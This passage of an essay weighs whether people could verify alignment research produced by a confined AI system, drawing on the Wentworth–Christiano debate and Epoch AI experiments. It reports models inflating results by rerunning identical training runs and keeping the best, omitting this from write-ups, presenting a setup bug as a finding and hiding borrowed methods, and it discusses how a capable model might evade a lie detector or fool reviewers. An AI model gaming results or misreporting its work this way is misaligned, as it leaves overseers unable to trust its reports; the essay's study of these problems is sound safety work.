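Wentworth gives a case where producing something is clearly easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. So a person who asks for a program that stops may get one that nobody can confirm will stop.

Christiano replies that the customer can send the work back. Suppose the producer delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one. Most mathematicians would expect it to run forever, but the customer doesn't have to settle the question. The customer can ask for a program that obviously halts, such as one with no loops or one in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. This excludes many programs that do halt, but the customer usually loses little because plenty of useful programs remain.

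The producer can also supply evidence that makes a hard check easy. Another reader gave the example of a claim that a number is the product of exactly two primes. Someone who receives only a large number, such as RSA-896, has no practical way to confirm this short of factoring it, but someone who also receives the two primes can confirm it in seconds. A customer can therefore refuse any claim that arrives without such evidence.

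Wentworth thought this less promising when the producer is an adversary. The rule "reject whatever you cannot follow" works only if reviewers know when they have failed to follow something. An adversary would look for a program that seems certain to halt but does not, and the reviewers would have no reason to reject it.

Christiano doubted that many faults are hard to confirm once someone has pointed them out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that a layperson could usually recognise a trick quickly after somebody pointed it out. He asked for examples in which confirming a real fault takes serious time or expertise. Wentworth answered that people would mostly miss such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also pointed to juries,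 which hear lawyers expose each other's errors and still reach unreliable verdicts.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument for software. If Alice says that a program is insecure and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove her point by breaking in. But if she says that an alignment method will fail on a future system, she has no system to test, so reviewers have to judge her reasoning directly.

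A strict rule against obscure outputs prevents some false acceptances but also leads people to reject good work. In the earlier model of checking, it raises d and also f, the share of good outputs that people reject. Experts who can follow 30 of a textbook's 40 chapters may still learn a great deal, even if they discard the rest. They gain very little if they can follow only the chapters they could have written themselves, and Yudkowsky predicts something close to this. How much alignment research is both new and easy to follow is an empirical question that the three arguments don't settle.

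### How people have graded AI research

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on the work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round, in October, used six models and 11 tasks. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment.

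One mistake shows why somebody still had to check everything. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was correct, but a reader who didn't examine the setup would have learned something false about the models.

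Epoch AI published a second round on 17 November. Hong (2026) reports that this time none of six models reached the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

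Because of that last weakness, a model reviewing its own research, or a copy's, would accept poor work even without any intention to deceive. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about AI-written papers. It compares an automated reviewer with a form of peer review that also considers the materials behind each paper, and warns against trusting the automated reviewer alone.

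Epoch AI's staff could grade this work by hand because they regularly do the same tasks and know what a good result looks like. Shadow evaluation gives graders a similar advantage. Researchers give AI agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. In trials on two submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but that is little evidence that their conclusions were sound. The papers' authors could judge the conclusions because they had already done the research, an advantage that reviewers of a textbook from the future would not have.

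In some sciences, researchers are already producing ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses can be a good thing if it lets them pick better ones. But the results suggest that if a confined system produced ideas about alignment faster, people would soon fall behind in testing them.

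### An improvement made of random noise

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most detailed recent experiment, in which Epoch AI asked models to make a discovery that researchers had already made. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their results with SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

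Neither technique came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of it. But it also made training much slower, and after allowing for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The write-ups gave a different impression. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Two identical runs rarely get exactly the same score, so the best of many looks like an improvement even if the technique does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. Both models described their techniques at length without making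 clear that these were unhelpful, borrowed or both.

The size of the illusion depends on how often a researcher tries. Suppose that scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, in the usual bell-shaped pattern, and that the technique is useless:

| Identical runs | Average score of the best run, above the true level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |
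| 100 | 2.5 points |

Someone who suspects this can rerun the winning setup. The average of four fresh runs is typically within half a point of the true value, so an apparent gain of 1.9 points would shrink to about zero. The check is reliable and doesn't require judging whether the model is honest. But it takes a lot of compute when each run means training a model, and it has to be repeated for every claim. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes the AI less useful.

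It is unclear whether the models meant to deceive anyone, and Owen and Bye leave open the possibility that the models were confused or inconsistent. But the models' own records showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. People who run a confined system could require such records and carry out the training runs themselves, so that the system could not omit any runs. They would still have to notice subtler faults, such as the output limit in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment.

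Newer models did not solve the problem, even though the solution, SDPO, was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and did not disclose that its method was based on earlier work. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. These experiments were in ordinary machine learning, where a score shows whether a technique worked. Much alignment research has no such score, so an inflated claim would be harder to expose.

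### What others can reproduce and what they have to judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. People can judge empirical work, such as experiments on models, much as they judge other science. Conceptual work, such as working out which dangers matter or what a safety argument has to establish, provides much less feedback. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical work first would help people do the rest safely.

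A textbook would contain both, often on the same page. The table uses invented claims to show how differently reviewers would have to treat them:

| Claim in the textbook | How people could check it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem says that a training method removes a certain incentive to deceive | With a proof in Lean | Whether real systems meet the theorem's assumptions |
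| The method halves the number of lies that a current model tells on a test | Another team trains a model and repeats the test | Whether the test covers the lies that matter |
| A particular group of signals inside the model shows when it is lying | Researchers alter the signals and observe the answers | Whether the model could learn to lie without them |
| The method will still work on a much stronger system | By argument, and by trials on weaker systems | Most of what people want to know |

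Reviewers can settle much of what is in the second column without trusting the author. They could ask the confined system for complete code, data and predictions, then give the experiments to a team that doesn't know what result to expect. A faked effect would usually disappear when that team ran the experiments. A confined system would therefore be a valuable source of experimental ideas even if people believed nothing it said about why the experiments mattered.

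The last row is harder because the effect may change as systems become more capable. Suppose a lie detector catches 99% of lies from a small model, 98% from one ten times larger and 97% from one a hundred times larger. From this trend, we might expect 96% for the next model. But if that model is the first that can work out how the detector operates and avoid it, the figure could be close to zero, and no one could have predicted the drop from the three earlier measurements. Yudkowsky expects such a change because an AI that understands its situation can choose how it appears to the people testing it.

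People can test this sort of judgment to some extent. They could give the confined system data only on older models, ask it to predict how a method will perform on newer ones, and check those predictions by experiment. Epoch AI used much the same idea when it chose a discovery that was missing from the models' training data. A system with a long record of accurate predictions would deserve more confidence, and its explanations might help experts make such predictions themselves.

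A record like that covers only systems that people could study safely. An honest author could still be wrong about the first system capable of defeating its overseers, and a hostile one could predict accurately until asked about that system. Experts would have to decide whether the reasons for expecting the method to work still applied before they built that system on the textbook's advice, and they could not repeat the experiment on it first.
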